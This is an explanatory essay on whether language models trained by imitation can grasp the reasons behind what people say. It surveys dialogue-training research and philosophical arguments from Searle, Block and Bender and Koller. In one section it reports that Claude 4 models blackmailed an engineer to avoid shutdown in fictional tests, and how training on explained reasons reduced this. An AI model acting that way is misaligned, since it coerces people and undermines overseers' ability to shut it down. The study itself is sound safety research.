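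Simulated users may also make the reasons too easy to find. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 real conversations with chatbots to simulated ones about the same tasks. People wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while GPT-4o-mini playing "a human user" wrote 418. The simulated users also said more about their circumstances, expressed joy more often and gave the chatbot far more praise. Mind2Dialogue's simulator writes about 41 words per message, compared with 98 for a model given a plain prompt, but the real users in Liu and Yun's study averaged about 21. The settings differ, so this comparison is rough. If simulated users do spell out more than real ones, the student gets too little practice with the background that speakers leave unsaid, which was Li's concern.

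### Who supplied the reasons?

HumanLM used GPT-5-mini to infer what YouTube commenters had felt or wanted from their words, without asking them. Mind2Dialogue used GPT-4o-mini to invent both its users and their states. In both systems, the reasons came from or through a language model that had learned mostly from text. A critic could fairly object that the researchers only transferred what one model had learned into another, without adding a new source of reasons.

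The objection weakens the strong conclusion, that a model can learn nothing from text about why people say things, more than it weakens the two systems. If that conclusion were true, GPT-5-mini's scores for beliefs and goals would have been noise, and training on them would not have produced replies that 111 people found closer to their own. GPT-5-mini most likely learned about people's reasons from large amounts of text.

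Both helper models had also gone through later stages of training as assistants, so a defender of the strong conclusion could credit those stages and argue that pretraining alone would not have been enough. The results don't rule this out, although Kwon's probes and the scores of recent base models on implicature make it harder to believe.

GPT-5-mini also could not check whether a reason was true, only whether a proposed state fitted the reply. At the two colleges with identical transcripts, "has to revise tonight" fits the exam excuse, so HumanLM would get full marks for it even where every student was lying. It therefore learns the reasons that a reader would find plausible. In Mind2Dialogue, the recorded reason is correct by definition, because the user exists only in the record. But real people may not have reasons like the ones GPT-4o-mini invents for these users.

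### The thoughts behind ordinary text

The evidence against premise 4 would be stronger if a model could find useful reasons without a better-informed model to supply or judge them. In *Quiet-STaR*, Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) tried to train a model to do this on ordinary web pages. They point out that nearly every kind of writing leaves reasoning unstated, such as the missing steps in a proof or the guesses people make about each other's minds in a conversation.

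Their method makes the model pause after each token of a text and write several short thoughts. The program then checks how probable the next few real words are after each thought. Thoughts that do better than the average for that point become more likely in future. *RLP*, a later method, compares each thought with having no thought at all:

reward = log P(next word | text so far, thought) − log P(next word | text so far)

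Suppose a story has reached the line "Sorry, I have an exam tomorrow", and the next word is "Pity". Without a thought, the model gives "Pity" a probability of 5 per cent. After the thought "so she can't come to the party", it gives 20 per cent, and the reward is ln(0.20/0.05), or about 1.4. If the thought were instead "exams are held in large halls" and the probability fell to 2 per cent, the reward would be about −0.9. The reward is calculated from the probability of the actual next word, so no one has to tell the model what a good reason looks like.

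Zelikman and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral this way, mostly on mathematical web pages. Without training on either test, its score rose from 36.3 to 47.2 per cent on common-sense questions and from 5.9 to 10.9 per cent on school mathematics problems. When trained on more general web text, it scored 42.6 and 8.1 per cent. The thoughts hardly improved its word predictions on average, since most words need no thought, but they helped noticeably with difficult words.

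Zelikman and colleagues concede that, in principle, thoughts give no advantage to a perfect predictor, because its probabilities are already right. Thoughts add no facts that weren't already in the text or the model, but they give a real network more computation and a chance to work out in several steps what it can't work out in one.

*RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) made the fairest comparison with plain imitation. A small Qwen 3 base model received further training on the same text in two ways. Ordinary next-word prediction raised its average on mathematics and science tests from 30.3 to 30.9 per cent, while rewarding useful thoughts raised it to 36.0. The advantage remained when the ordinary method was given 35 times as much text to make up for the extra computation that thoughts require. It also remained after later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, though it was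 smaller, at 42.5 against 39.9. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) uses a simpler rule, which rewards the model only when it reasons its way to the right next token.

However, a thought can help prediction without being a reason. In one of Zelikman and colleagues' examples, a web page on proofs says that one of two steps tends to be the "trickiest for students". The thought just before those words was "in some sense - to be the more difficult", which roughly anticipates the wording but doesn't explain why the step is difficult. *RATIONALYST* (2024), a study of a similar method, found Quiet-STaR's thoughts harder for people to follow than those from its own method, and suggests that rewarding only accuracy may encourage shortcuts.

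Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, come closest to treating a reason as a hidden variable. They treat a passage X as the compressed result of unrecorded thinking z, and train a model both to guess z from X and to predict X with the help of z. They first had GPT-4o-mini add the missing background and reasoning to a collection of mathematical web pages. A model with 1.1 billion parameters trained on the expanded pages solved 25.4 per cent of a set of competition problems, compared with 5.7 per cent after repeated training on the original pages and 11.2 per cent after training on far more such pages without repetition. Training on pages rewritten to include reasoning, without separating the thoughts from the text, gave 19.4 per cent.

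After a start on GPT-4o-mini's thoughts, the small model could also improve on its own. For each passage it wrote four candidate thoughts, and the program picked one at random with chances in proportion to

P(z, X) / Q(z | X)

The numerator is the probability the model gives to the thought and the passage together, and the denominator is the probability that it suggests the thought after seeing the passage. This penalizes thoughts that just repeat the passage. Suppose a genuine explanation has a probability of 0.02 beforehand, gives the passage a probability of 0.1, and has a 0.04 chance of being suggested. Its weight is 0.02 × 0.1 / 0.04 = 0.05. A thought that repeats the passage might give it a probability of 0.9, but that thought has a probability of only 0.0001 beforehand and a 0.2 chance of being suggested, so its weight is only 0.00045. Ruan and colleagues trained a new model on the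 chosen thoughts, used it to generate better ones, and saw gains for at least three rounds.

Mathematics is a favourable case because the missing steps follow from what is on the page. For more varied web text, the best evidence comes from Kim, Kotha and colleagues' *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026). They had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model write explanations of how each part of a web page leads to the next, and inserted these into the page. A much smaller model trained on the result predicted new, unaltered web pages as well as if it had been trained on 1.8 times as much real text. The equivalent figure was 1.48 for adding paraphrases of the pages, and 1.64 for joining each page's paraphrases into one long document. Joining the paraphrases therefore gave about half of the advantage over plain paraphrasing without any explanations. The Llama model had also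 been trained on far more text than the small one, and its explanations may have passed on some information from that text. Kim and colleagues argue that this doesn't account for all of the gain, but they didn't train a model to write its own explanations from scratch.

Some developers now ask for what Li said transcripts lacked, in nearly the terms he used. A prompt in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) tells a model to reconstruct how a web text came to be written, including the background knowledge and common sense that drive the events in it, so that another model can train on the answer. But the main tests in all this work cover mathematics, science and text prediction. Of these tests, the common-sense questions that Zelikman and colleagues used come closest to asking why somebody said something.

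### Reasons for a model's own conduct

Anthropic has run a related experiment on how its models behave, rather than how they interpret other people. Its Claude 4 models had sometimes acted harmfully in fictional tests, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar situations. This reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent.

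The researchers then generated new replies to the same kind of scenario, with extra instructions that made the assistant more likely to discuss its values and the ethics of the choice. Like the first set, these replies showed the right behaviour, but they also explained it. The researchers removed the instructions before training, so the model was trained only on the replies. With the best version, misconduct fell to about 3 per cent.

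Both experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so the model learned its reasons by copying them. Copying synthetic thoughts achieved much less in HumanLM's data. The tasks are too different for a proper comparison, but one likely explanation is that the same considerations apply across ethical dilemmas, whereas a thought that explains one stranger's comment on the news is little help in explaining another's.

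Training on reasons also improved behaviour in new situations. In another dataset, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this data improved results on the original tests as much as 85 million tokens of examples resembling those tests, and the resulting model also behaved better in a broader set of checks. The quality of the writing mattered here too. As the last step in making the dataset, Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped that step, the rate of misconduct rose from about 1 per cent back to 19 per cent.

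## Having a purpose in conversation

Vinyals and Le admitted that they had trained their 2015 chatbot on the wrong objective. People usually talk to exchange information or get something done, often over many turns, but they trained the chatbot only to predict the next line. Their point is that the machine has no reason of its own for saying anything, which is different from Li's worry that it wouldn't know why other people say things.

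A speaker can understand why people say things without having a purpose of her own, or the reverse. A court interpreter who puts a barrister's question into French knows why the barrister asked it, but she has no use for the answer herself. A toddler who asks for juice has a reason for speaking but little idea why adults say most of what they say.

In one of Vinyals and Le's sample helpdesk chats, a user's browser kept crashing. In reply to a question from the model about his operating system, he said he had Linux. Soon afterwards the model produced a question about whether it was a Windows machine, then a remark that the machine had Linux on it, and then a question about whether it was Windows XP or Windows 7. A technician asks about the operating system because different systems need different repairs, whereas the model produced these questions because technicians' messages often contain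 them. After the user repeated that he had Linux, the model did suggest commands that work on Linux, so his answers were of some use. It also wrote that it would try connecting and then that this was done, although it could only write text.

### A travel agent's question

*Zero-Shot Goal-Directed Dialogue via RL on Imagined Conversations* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) uses the example of a travel agent. A customer wants ideas for her holiday, and the right answer depends on things the agent doesn't know, such as her budget and how active she is. A good agent asks about these, or suggests the beach to see how she reacts.

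Suppose that 60 per cent of customers want to hike and 40 per cent want the beach. An agent who recommends hiking straight away is right 60 per cent of the time. If asking first raises this to 95 per cent, the question adds 35 percentage points. Now suppose the customer has mentioned her new walking boots, which makes hiking 90 per cent likely. Asking would then add only 5 points, which may not justify the delay. Asking would add nothing if she had already said that she wants to hike.

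An agent with a purpose asks more questions when it knows less. A system that copies transcripts asks about as often as human agents did at similar points in a conversation. Those agents had purposes, so the results are often the same, and a good copier can also learn to recommend beaches to people who mention sand. But the system asks too few questions when it knows less than the people it copies. For example, a helpdesk worker who can see the server has little need to ask about it, and a system that copies the worker without seeing the server will ask just as little.

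### Rewarding longer conversations

Li tried to give a chatbot an aim. In *Teaching Machines to Converse*, he had two copies of a chatbot trained on film subtitles talk to each other, and they soon got stuck. In one conversation, each copy answered "See you later" with "See you later" for as long as the program ran. Li then used reinforcement learning to raise the chatbot's total reward over a simulated conversation. The reward had three parts:

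- how unlikely the other speaker was to answer with one of eight dull phrases, such as "I have no idea"
- how much a speaker's new line differed from its own previous line
- how closely the line fitted what came before, by the mutual-information measure that Li had used against dull replies

The second part of the reward is the negative logarithm of the similarity between the network's summaries of the two lines. A similarity of 0.95 gives a reward of about 0.05, and a similarity of 0.3 gives about 1.2. Answering "See you later" with "See you later" therefore gives almost no reward.

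Conversations between the rewarded chatbots lasted 4.48 turns on average, compared with 2.68 for an ordinary model and 3.40 for one that used only mutual information. This measure is partly circular, since Li counted a conversation as over when a speaker gave a dull reply or repeated itself, which the reward also penalized. The human judgments in *Teaching Machines to Converse* are better evidence. Judges preferred the rewarded chatbot's five-turn conversations 72 per cent of the time and the mutual-information model's 12 per cent of the time. For single replies, the figures were 40 and 36 per cent. The reward improved whole conversations much more than single replies, as one would hope from training on a longer-term aim.

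The aim was a poor substitute for a reason to talk. The rewarded chatbot tended to end its turns with a question, such as "I'm 16, why are you asking?", which keeps a conversation going whether or not anyone wants to know the answer. In one simulation, two copies kept asking each other's name and age, and both kept giving the name Daniel and the age twelve. Li said the system could repeat itself after a few turns because it took only a short stretch of dialogue into account. He also conceded that no hand-written reward could cover everything that matters in a conversation.

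He next trained a second network to distinguish human dialogues from machine-written ones, and rewarded the chatbot when that network classified its replies as human. Judges preferred the results, but this method still trains the chatbot to imitate people, just in a different way.

### Asking for missing information

Elsewhere in *Teaching Machines to Converse*, Li gave a bot a better reason to ask. A teacher asked it about films, and it looked for the answer in a database. In one version, with crowdworkers as teachers, Li deleted the fact the bot needed. One bot had to guess. Another said "I don't know. What's the answer?", got a reply in the teacher's own words, and, after some unrelated questions, had to answer the original one. The bot that asked was right 79.7 per cent of the time, compared with 30.8 per cent for the one that guessed.

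The design of the task nearly guarantees a large gap, because the teacher supplies the fact that Li removed. Li also fixed the wording of the bot's question, so the bot learned only to recognize the answer in a person's reply and retrieve it later. Even this was hard for a simpler version of the network, which made less use of the words around an unfamiliar name and scored only 42.2 per cent. In another task with human teachers, where the bot could ask only whether a particular fact from its database was relevant, asking raised its accuracy from 71.2 to 77.4 per cent.

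Li's experiment with simulated teachers comes closer to giving a bot a real purpose, because the bot had to decide whether to ask a question. It earned 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and asking carried a penalty between 0 and 2, which represented the teacher's patience. If asking raises the chance of a right answer from 30 to 80 per cent, the expected reward before the penalty rises from 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so asking is worthwhile if the penalty is below 1. If the bot is already 90 per cent likely to be right, even a question that guarantees a right answer is worthwhile only if the penalty is below 0.2.

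The bots learned roughly this pattern. Those that lacked the information always asked when the penalty for asking was small and asked less as it grew, while well-informed bots stopped asking at a smaller penalty. Li decided in advance what kind of question each bot could ask and allowed only one question per conversation. The bots therefore learned when a question was worth the penalty, but they didn't have to work out what they needed to know.

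### What the failed imitator copied

Another of Li's experiments seems to show imitation failing completely. In *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop*, Li, Miller and colleagues (2016) gave a bot short stories and asked it questions about them, such as where Mary was after she went to the hallway and then to the kitchen. A simulated teacher confirmed right answers, adding a reward half the time, and supplied the right answer when the bot was wrong. The researchers trained the bot on the results, had it answer a new batch of questions, and repeated this for six rounds.

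| Training method | Correct, round 1 | Correct, round 3 | Correct, round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 24% | 23% | 23% |
| Imitating only rewarded answers | 74% | 90% | 98% |
| Predicting the teacher's comment | 99% | 100% | 29% |
| Predicting comments, with different kinds balanced | 99% | 97% | 97% |

The result in the top row depends on what the bot was imitating. The first batch of answers came from a network with random settings, so most were presumably wrong, and the imitating bot seems to have copied them all. Li and colleagues don't say this outright, but they report that the same kind of network scored 100 per cent when they trained it on correct answers.

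Weston (2016) had deliberately varied the quality of the answers in *Dialog-based Language Learning*. Networks that copied an expert also scored 100 per cent. With the same partial rewards as in Li's experiment, copying answers that were right half the time gave 90 per cent, probably because the wrong answers were spread over many places and the right one was still the most common. Copying answers that were right a tenth of the time gave 22 per cent, close to the score of Li's imitating bot. The experiment therefore shows, unsurprisingly, that copying bad answers works badly. The much more successful method in the second row is also imitation, with the same loss, and uses the reward only to choose which answers to copy.

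The bot that predicted the teacher's comments is more relevant to Li's larger argument. It received no rewards and did not learn to copy answers. To predict whether the teacher will say "Yes, that's right!" or "No, the answer is kitchen", a network has to work out where Mary is. Weston found that a network trained this way scored 99 per cent even when only 1 per cent of the answers in its training dialogues were right. A network that copied the answers in the same kind of dialogue scored 19 per cent. The transcripts contained the information the network needed, and its success depended on which speaker's words it had to predict. In pretraining, a language model predicts both sides of a conversation, so it has more in common with the successful network than one might conclude from the 23 per cent figure.

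These teachers made learning easy by stating the right answer whenever the bot was wrong. When Weston's teachers said only "right" or "wrong", the score of the bot trained on 1 per cent correct answers fell to 30 per cent. The method was also unstable in Li's experiment. Once the bot was nearly always right, it received too few negative comments and began to predict the same comment every time. Balancing the kinds of comment in the training data fixed the problem.

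Comments from real people also helped, but less. Li and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 correct answers to crowdworkers' questions about films, and it scored 33.3 per cent. After further training on people's comments about 10,000 of its own answers, without any rewards, it scored 43.1 per cent.

### Aims that take several turns

A question about Mary is over after one answer, but planning a holiday takes longer. Hong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 invent customers with hidden preferences and write conversations in which a travel agent succeeded or failed. It also revised conversations in which the customer gave too much away at the start. They then trained GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, on these conversations in three ways: by copying all of them, by copying only the successful ones, and by reinforcement learning. The last version chooses each word w, given the dialogue so far H,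 with a probability proportional to

P(w | H) × exp(β × (Q(H, w) − V(H)))

P is the ordinary language model's probability for the word. Q estimates how well the conversation will turn out after that word, V estimates how well it will turn out after the best available word, and β sets how much the difference between Q and V matters. If β is 5 and a word would lower the estimated chance of success from 0.8 to 0.4, its weight falls to about 14 per cent of its original value. The system still depends on imitation to generate what a travel agent might say, and the reward helps it choose among the possibilities.

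In one test conversation, a customer says that a suggestion is tempting but that she has to stick to her budget. The model that had copied successful conversations assured her that it would keep tailoring its recommendations to her budget, but didn't recommend anything cheaper. The model trained by reinforcement learning offered cheaper alternatives. Twelve people rated how well each model did its job in such conversations, on a scale of 1 to 5:

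| Training on the same conversations | Travel advice | Teaching a concept |
|---|---|---|
| Copying all of them | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Copying the successful ones | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.8 | 3.9 |

Choosing good examples to copy worked for questions about Mary but not here, probably because a successful conversation contains many lines that didn't help it succeed, and a copier learns those too. However, Hong and colleagues picked three difficult situations for each task because they expected copying to fail there, and they expected the methods to do about equally well in typical conversations. The advantage also didn't always come from better questions. The ratings for asking useful questions were nearly equal on the travel task, at 2.5, 2.2 and 2.6, but were 1.9, 2.2 and 4.0 on the teaching task.

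They also compared their small model with GPT-3.5, which they had told to find out about the customer. GPT-3.5 tended to ask many questions at once or recommend several activities, and its messages averaged 118 tokens, compared with 43 for the small model. In tests with 50 simulated customers, GPT-3.5's first recommendation was right 18 per cent of the time and the small model's 44 per cent. By the end of the conversation, the figures were 82 and 86 per cent. Well-chosen questions mainly spared customers some wrong suggestions, at least when the customers were simulated and answered frankly.

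Copying without a purpose is easier to see in actions than in words. *Don't Copy the Teacher* examines recordings of one person following another's instructions to do chores in a simulated home. In 28 per cent of the recordings from rooms set aside for testing, someone put an object down and picked it up again, perhaps out of boredom or curiosity. A model trained to copy these people did the same in 47 per cent of its tasks in such rooms, and often got stuck repeating pointless actions ten or more times. FILM, a system that turned the dialogue into a list of subtasks and then planned how to do them, never did this.

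FILM had explicit goals but was still bad at the chores. Given the whole dialogue, it completed 2.9 per cent of the tasks in unfamiliar rooms, compared with 0.5 per cent for the copier. The researchers also looked at tasks in which the person doing the chore had needed something from a closed cupboard and might have had to ask where it was. None of the three systems tested completed any of these tasks by using the answer.

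Meta's Cicero, which its developers described in the journal *Science* in 2022, connected talk to action much more successfully. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. One part of Cicero predicted what the other players would do and planned moves for itself and for the player it was writing to. A language model then wrote a message based on those moves. To train the language model, the developers took messages from human games and had another model label each one with the moves its writer probably intended. Like HumanLM, Cicero learned from reasons that a machine had inferred. But when Cicero offered a neighbour support, the offer was based on moves it planned to make, although it could later revise the plan. In 40 games in an online league, it scored more than twice the human players' average.

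Planning also protects a player from an obvious trick. In records of human games, "thanks for agreeing to leave Burgundy" normally follows an agreement to leave Burgundy. A system that only copied the records could learn to leave whenever someone thanked it, even if it had never agreed to, much as the network that learned to drive relied on the brake light. A planner can first work out whether leaving would benefit it. Cicero could do this because Diplomacy has a score and a known set of legal moves, which most conversations lack.

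### Do assistants ask and check?

An assistant that aims to help somebody should ask when a request is unclear and check that it has understood. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) had GPT-3.5 supply messages in existing human conversations and counted how often it did either. In one collection, it asked for clarification 84.8 per cent less often than the people had. It also asked at different points. On a scale of agreement with people, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, it scored 0.23 for the placement of clarifying questions and about 11 for follow-up questions and acknowledgements. People agreed with each other significantly more. GPT-4 also did less than people to establish common ground.

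*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) used records of people talking to real assistants. The assistants asked for clarification significantly less often than users had to correct a misunderstanding, so users did most of the repair. When a person played the assistant, corrections and reworded requests were rare, at 3 and 4 per cent, though the tasks were different. The assistants also acknowledged what users said more often than people do, which the researchers think gives a false sense of being understood. An assistant can copy a phrase like "Got it!" without checking whether it has understood the user.

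These figures come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and conversations recorded before spring 2025, so they may exaggerate the problem in current assistants. They are still surprising, because developers had trained these systems on human preferences as well as on text. Hong and colleagues suggest that preference training may be part of the cause, because it usually scores one reply at a time. In the travel example, an immediate recommendation suits 60 per cent of customers. If graders reward only replies that contain a suitable recommendation, guessing scores 0.6 on average and asking scores 0. If they grade the finished conversation instead, asking scores 0.95, or 0.85 after a deduction of 0.1 for the customer's time. Training on approval could therefore stop a model from asking questions it had learned to ask from human transcripts. Hong and colleagues argue for this effect but did not measure it, and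 it would be smaller if graders rewarded useful questions.

*CollabLLM* (2025) changes what the reward measures. For each possible reply, the program simulates how the conversation might continue, scores the whole conversation by how well it serves the user's goal g, and takes the average:

reward(reply) = E[R(whole conversation | g)]

E stands for the average over the simulated continuations. A clarifying question gets credit for the better answer it makes possible two turns later. Because the method estimates what a reply causes, it avoids one weakness of learning from records, where a question may have accompanied success without causing it. But it needs realistic simulated users. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* found that simulated users said more about their circumstances than real ones did. An assistant that practised on them might learn that one question is always enough.

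Someone also has to decide what R should measure, and a system can earn a high reward without understanding the people it serves. An automated travel agent rewarded for bookings only has to learn which questions and suggestions lead to bookings. It might learn that customers who want to be near the sea usually accept a beach resort. This would work well until a woman says she wants to stay by the sea to scatter her father's ashes. If the system recommends a lively beach resort, it will lose the booking. Customers like her are rare, so the mistake hardly lowers the average reward, and further training does little to make the system learn why she is going.

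## Understanding what someone says

Premise 5 of Li's argument is that understanding communication requires grasping the reasons behind utterances. This can be true or false depending on what "understanding" means. An automated travel agent can understand a customer in the sense that it usually books people the right holiday, or in the sense that it knows why she wants to be by the sea. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the field deeply divided over whether a model that can read between the lines understands what it reads. Its example of reading between the lines is inferring that people probably don't much admire a colleague whom they praise only for being on time. The disagreement is partly about what models do and partly about what "understand" means.

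### Three senses of understanding

In one sense, a system understands the student who says "Sorry, I have an exam tomorrow" if it responds appropriately. It should reply with something like "good luck" rather than "see you there", and it shouldn't ask her an hour later what she'll be wearing. To understand such remarks in general, it would have to do this however she worded her excuse, and notice when a similar remark wasn't an excuse. In this sense of understanding, premise 5 is a factual claim, and it is false for short exchanges because the word "Sorry" is enough of a cue for a suitable reply. The premise becomes more plausible as the conversation gets longer, because the system could make a mistake at every turn.

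A stricter standard requires the system to grasp what she meant and why she said it. The system would have to recognize that she is declining, connect this with the exam, and know what might change her answer. Premise 5 is then true almost by definition, and the argument depends on premise 4, which is about whether copying can teach a system to do this.

In the most demanding sense, understanding what someone says means taking part in the conversation as someone with beliefs and intentions. A friend who says "good luck" believes that the student has an exam and intends to encourage her, and he may feel disappointed that she isn't coming. A system would understand in this sense only if it had states that functioned as such beliefs and intentions, and on some views only if it also experienced something. Premise 5 is doubtful for this sense, because even a toddler asking for juice takes part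 in this way.

Li's conclusion is about grasping the reasons behind what people say, but his example in *Teaching Machines to Converse* doesn't show that this is needed, because a chatbot in the friend's place could reply appropriately without grasping them.

### What she meant, and why she said it

The best-known account of what it takes to mean something is in Grice's *Meaning* (1957). Grice compares two ways of letting a man know that his wife is too familiar with someone: showing him a photograph of the pair and drawing him a picture of them. The photograph would make the husband suspicious even if he found it by accident, but the drawing would do so only if he realized that the person who drew it was trying to inform him and wasn't just doodling. Grice concludes that a person means something by the drawing but not by showing the photograph.

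The student could similarly have left her exam timetable where her friend would find it. He would have worked out that she wasn't coming, but she wouldn't have told him so. When she mentions the exam in answer to his invitation, Grice's account gives her three connected intentions:

1. Her friend should come to believe that she isn't coming.
2. He should recognize that she intends him to believe this.
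3. His recognizing it should be part of his reason for believing it.

Understanding a speaker means recognizing what she intends. Grice adds that speakers needn't consciously plan what they mean, so a lack of conscious planning wouldn't show that a chatbot means nothing.

Grice also requires that recognizing the speaker's intention give the listener a reason to respond, and not merely cause the response. He imagines a man who blushes whenever he hears a special grunt and recognizes that the speaker wants him to blush. Grice doesn't think the grunt means anything, because the man can't control his blushing. The requirement is about speakers, but it also suggests a contrast between listeners. A program in which the word "exam" triggers the words "good luck" resembles the man who blushes. A friend who wishes the student luck has taken her remark as a reason to believe she has an exam, and could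 have doubted it.

Only the effect that depends on this recognition is part of what a speaker means. If the student mentions the exam to avoid the host, avoiding him is a further aim, and she means the same thing she would if the exam were real. So the honest students and the excuse-makers at the two colleges with identical transcripts meant the same thing. A model could get their meaning right at both colleges and still have no way to determine why any particular student gave that answer.

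Understanding why something is so takes more than a correct belief about the reason. A program could store the sentence "she isn't coming because she has an exam" and only be able to print it. The philosopher Alison Hills argues that people who understand why something is so can use the connection between the fact and its explanation. They can follow an explanation, give one themselves, and extend it to similar cases. When they learn the reason, they can also draw the conclusion.

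To meet this standard, a system should be able to follow somebody's remark that the exam counts for half the marks, and explain the student's absence to a guest who asks where she is. It should also work out that a nurse with an early shift may stay in for much the same reason, but that someone whose exam was this morning doesn't have that reason. These abilities come in degrees, so a system might handle exams and early shifts well but not a guest who is fasting. Hills's account therefore undercuts the strong conclusion that copying can never produce understanding, because that conclusion assumes understanding is all-or-nothing.

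### Searle's Chinese room

Searle (1980) argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that a computer could give all the right answers and still understand nothing. His main example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but the program could answer that he didn't, because it had information about what normally happens in restaurants. In effect, Schank had supplied by hand some of the common-sense background that Li found missing from transcripts.

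Searle imagines himself locked in a room with several batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read. Instructions in English tell him how to match the symbols to one another by their shapes, and which symbols to pass back out. Unknown to him, one batch describes restaurants, another is a story and a third contains questions, and he is passing back the answers. With good enough instructions, nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. His argument has three premises:

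1. A person who knows no Chinese could carry out any program for answering questions in Chinese.
2. That person would still not understand Chinese.
3. A computer has nothing more, by virtue of running the program, than the person has.

It follows that running a program is never enough for understanding.

Critics usually object to the third premise or to the step from the person to the computer. Some argue that Searle is only one part of a larger system that includes the instructions and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle calls this the systems reply. He answers that he could memorize the instructions and work outdoors, so that the entire system was inside him, and still not understand a word of Chinese.

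That answer isn't conclusive, because someone can carry out a process without knowing what it achieves. Suppose the symbols stood for chess positions and Searle had memorized a good chess program. He could beat a strong player without knowing that he was playing a game, yet it would be odd to deny that his moves were chess moves. Searle could reply that an observer is free to interpret the symbols as chess, whereas having a mind must be a fact about the system itself. He thinks the brain's physical powers produce understanding, as particular chemical processes produce photosynthesis. His critics think the right organization is enough, whatever the system is made of. His thought experiment makes their view seem strange but doesn't refute it.

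Searle says his argument applies equally to ELIZA and to any other computer simulation of the mind, so it isn't specific to machines that learn by imitation. Schank's program, for example, had learned nothing from transcripts. He thinks adding a camera and mechanical arms wouldn't help, because the man in the room would just receive more symbols he couldn't interpret. If Searle is right, a system trained by rewards or on people's stated reasons understands no more than one that copies film subtitles, so his argument doesn't support Li's comparison between training methods.

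### Block's stored conversations

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that only copies. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, so a very large team of programmers could in principle list all those in which one party always responds sensibly, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the person's next message, it finds the conversations that begin with all three lines, and continues in the same way. If a student tells it that she has an exam tomorrow, it may type "good luck" because a programmer once wrote that reply.

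Such a machine would respond sensibly to anything, yet Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that the ability to respond sensibly isn't enough for intelligence, which also depends on how a system arrives at its responses. He thinks a machine would have its own intelligence if its makers had given it general ways of learning and solving problems. The machine with the list only relays the intelligence of its makers, like a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other.

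This is the limiting case of learning from transcripts. Suppose the list held real conversations, each repeated in proportion to how often people have it. Picking at random among those that match the dialogue so far would give every reply exactly the probability P(R | H), and no model could achieve a lower average loss. A system that works out why people say things would have the same loss if it assigned the same probabilities, so the training objective would not favor it over the list.

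Nobody could build Block's machine in practice. Block starts from an estimate that there are 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence.

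Block is right about definitions, but the size of his list of possible conversations matters a great deal for explaining how a real system works. No training set comes close to covering that list, so almost any long conversation will be new to a language model. A model that keeps replying sensibly can't be looking up the whole conversation and must be generalizing from others. It could still be generalizing crudely. Block suggests that a hybrid machine, with a smaller store of conversations and some tricks like ELIZA's, might do as well as most people, who misread sentences and get bored.

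*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows its lack of intelligence. A likely flaw in that behaviour is ignorance of recent events, since the programmers stopped writing before the conversation began. Block answers that they could have the machine play a Robinson Crusoe who has missed the last twenty-five years. People would accept such ignorance from a castaway, and it wouldn't show that he was stupid.

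### The octopus and the limits of text

Searle and Block allow their systems to converse perfectly. Bender and Koller predict that their octopus, which learns by listening to two islanders' telegraph messages, will eventually give itself away. They write the relation between expressions and intentions as

M ⊆ E × I

that is, as a set of pairs (e, i), each made up of an expression and an intention that someone can use it to convey. A text contains only the expressions, which they think isn't enough to learn the relation. They compare the octopus's position with the philosopher Stevan Harnad's example of someone who knows no Chinese and tries to learn it from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese.

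"Climbing towards NLU" also cites research on children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it. Infants in English-speaking homes learned to distinguish some Mandarin sounds after brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from television or radio. These findings are reasonable evidence about how children learn, but weaker evidence about language models, which are trained on far more language than any child hears and learn from it differently.

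Merrill and colleagues' proof about entailment casts doubt on the claim that meaning can't be learned from expressions alone. Other critics, including Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, have argued that the octopus lacks only one part of meaning, the connection between words and the things they refer to. It has never seen a coconut, but the messages could teach it how "coconut" relates to "tree", "hungry" and "heavy". Every step in the exam example depends on connections between words. An octopus that had overheard enough students could learn that exams call for revision and that revision takes up the evening, even if it couldn't recognize an exam hall.

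Bender and Koller tried their test on GPT-2. They told it that a bear was chasing them and that they had only some sticks, and the model replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" A current assistant would do much better, but a claim about learning from text alone doesn't apply to it because of its later stages of training.

Bender and Koller themselves mention a clearer test, which involves translation systems that learn from separate collections of text in two languages, without any translated sentences. They concede that if these systems became as accurate as those trained on translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they add that it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. If they can say the same about every other task, their argument is no longer a prediction about performance and is closer to Searle's.

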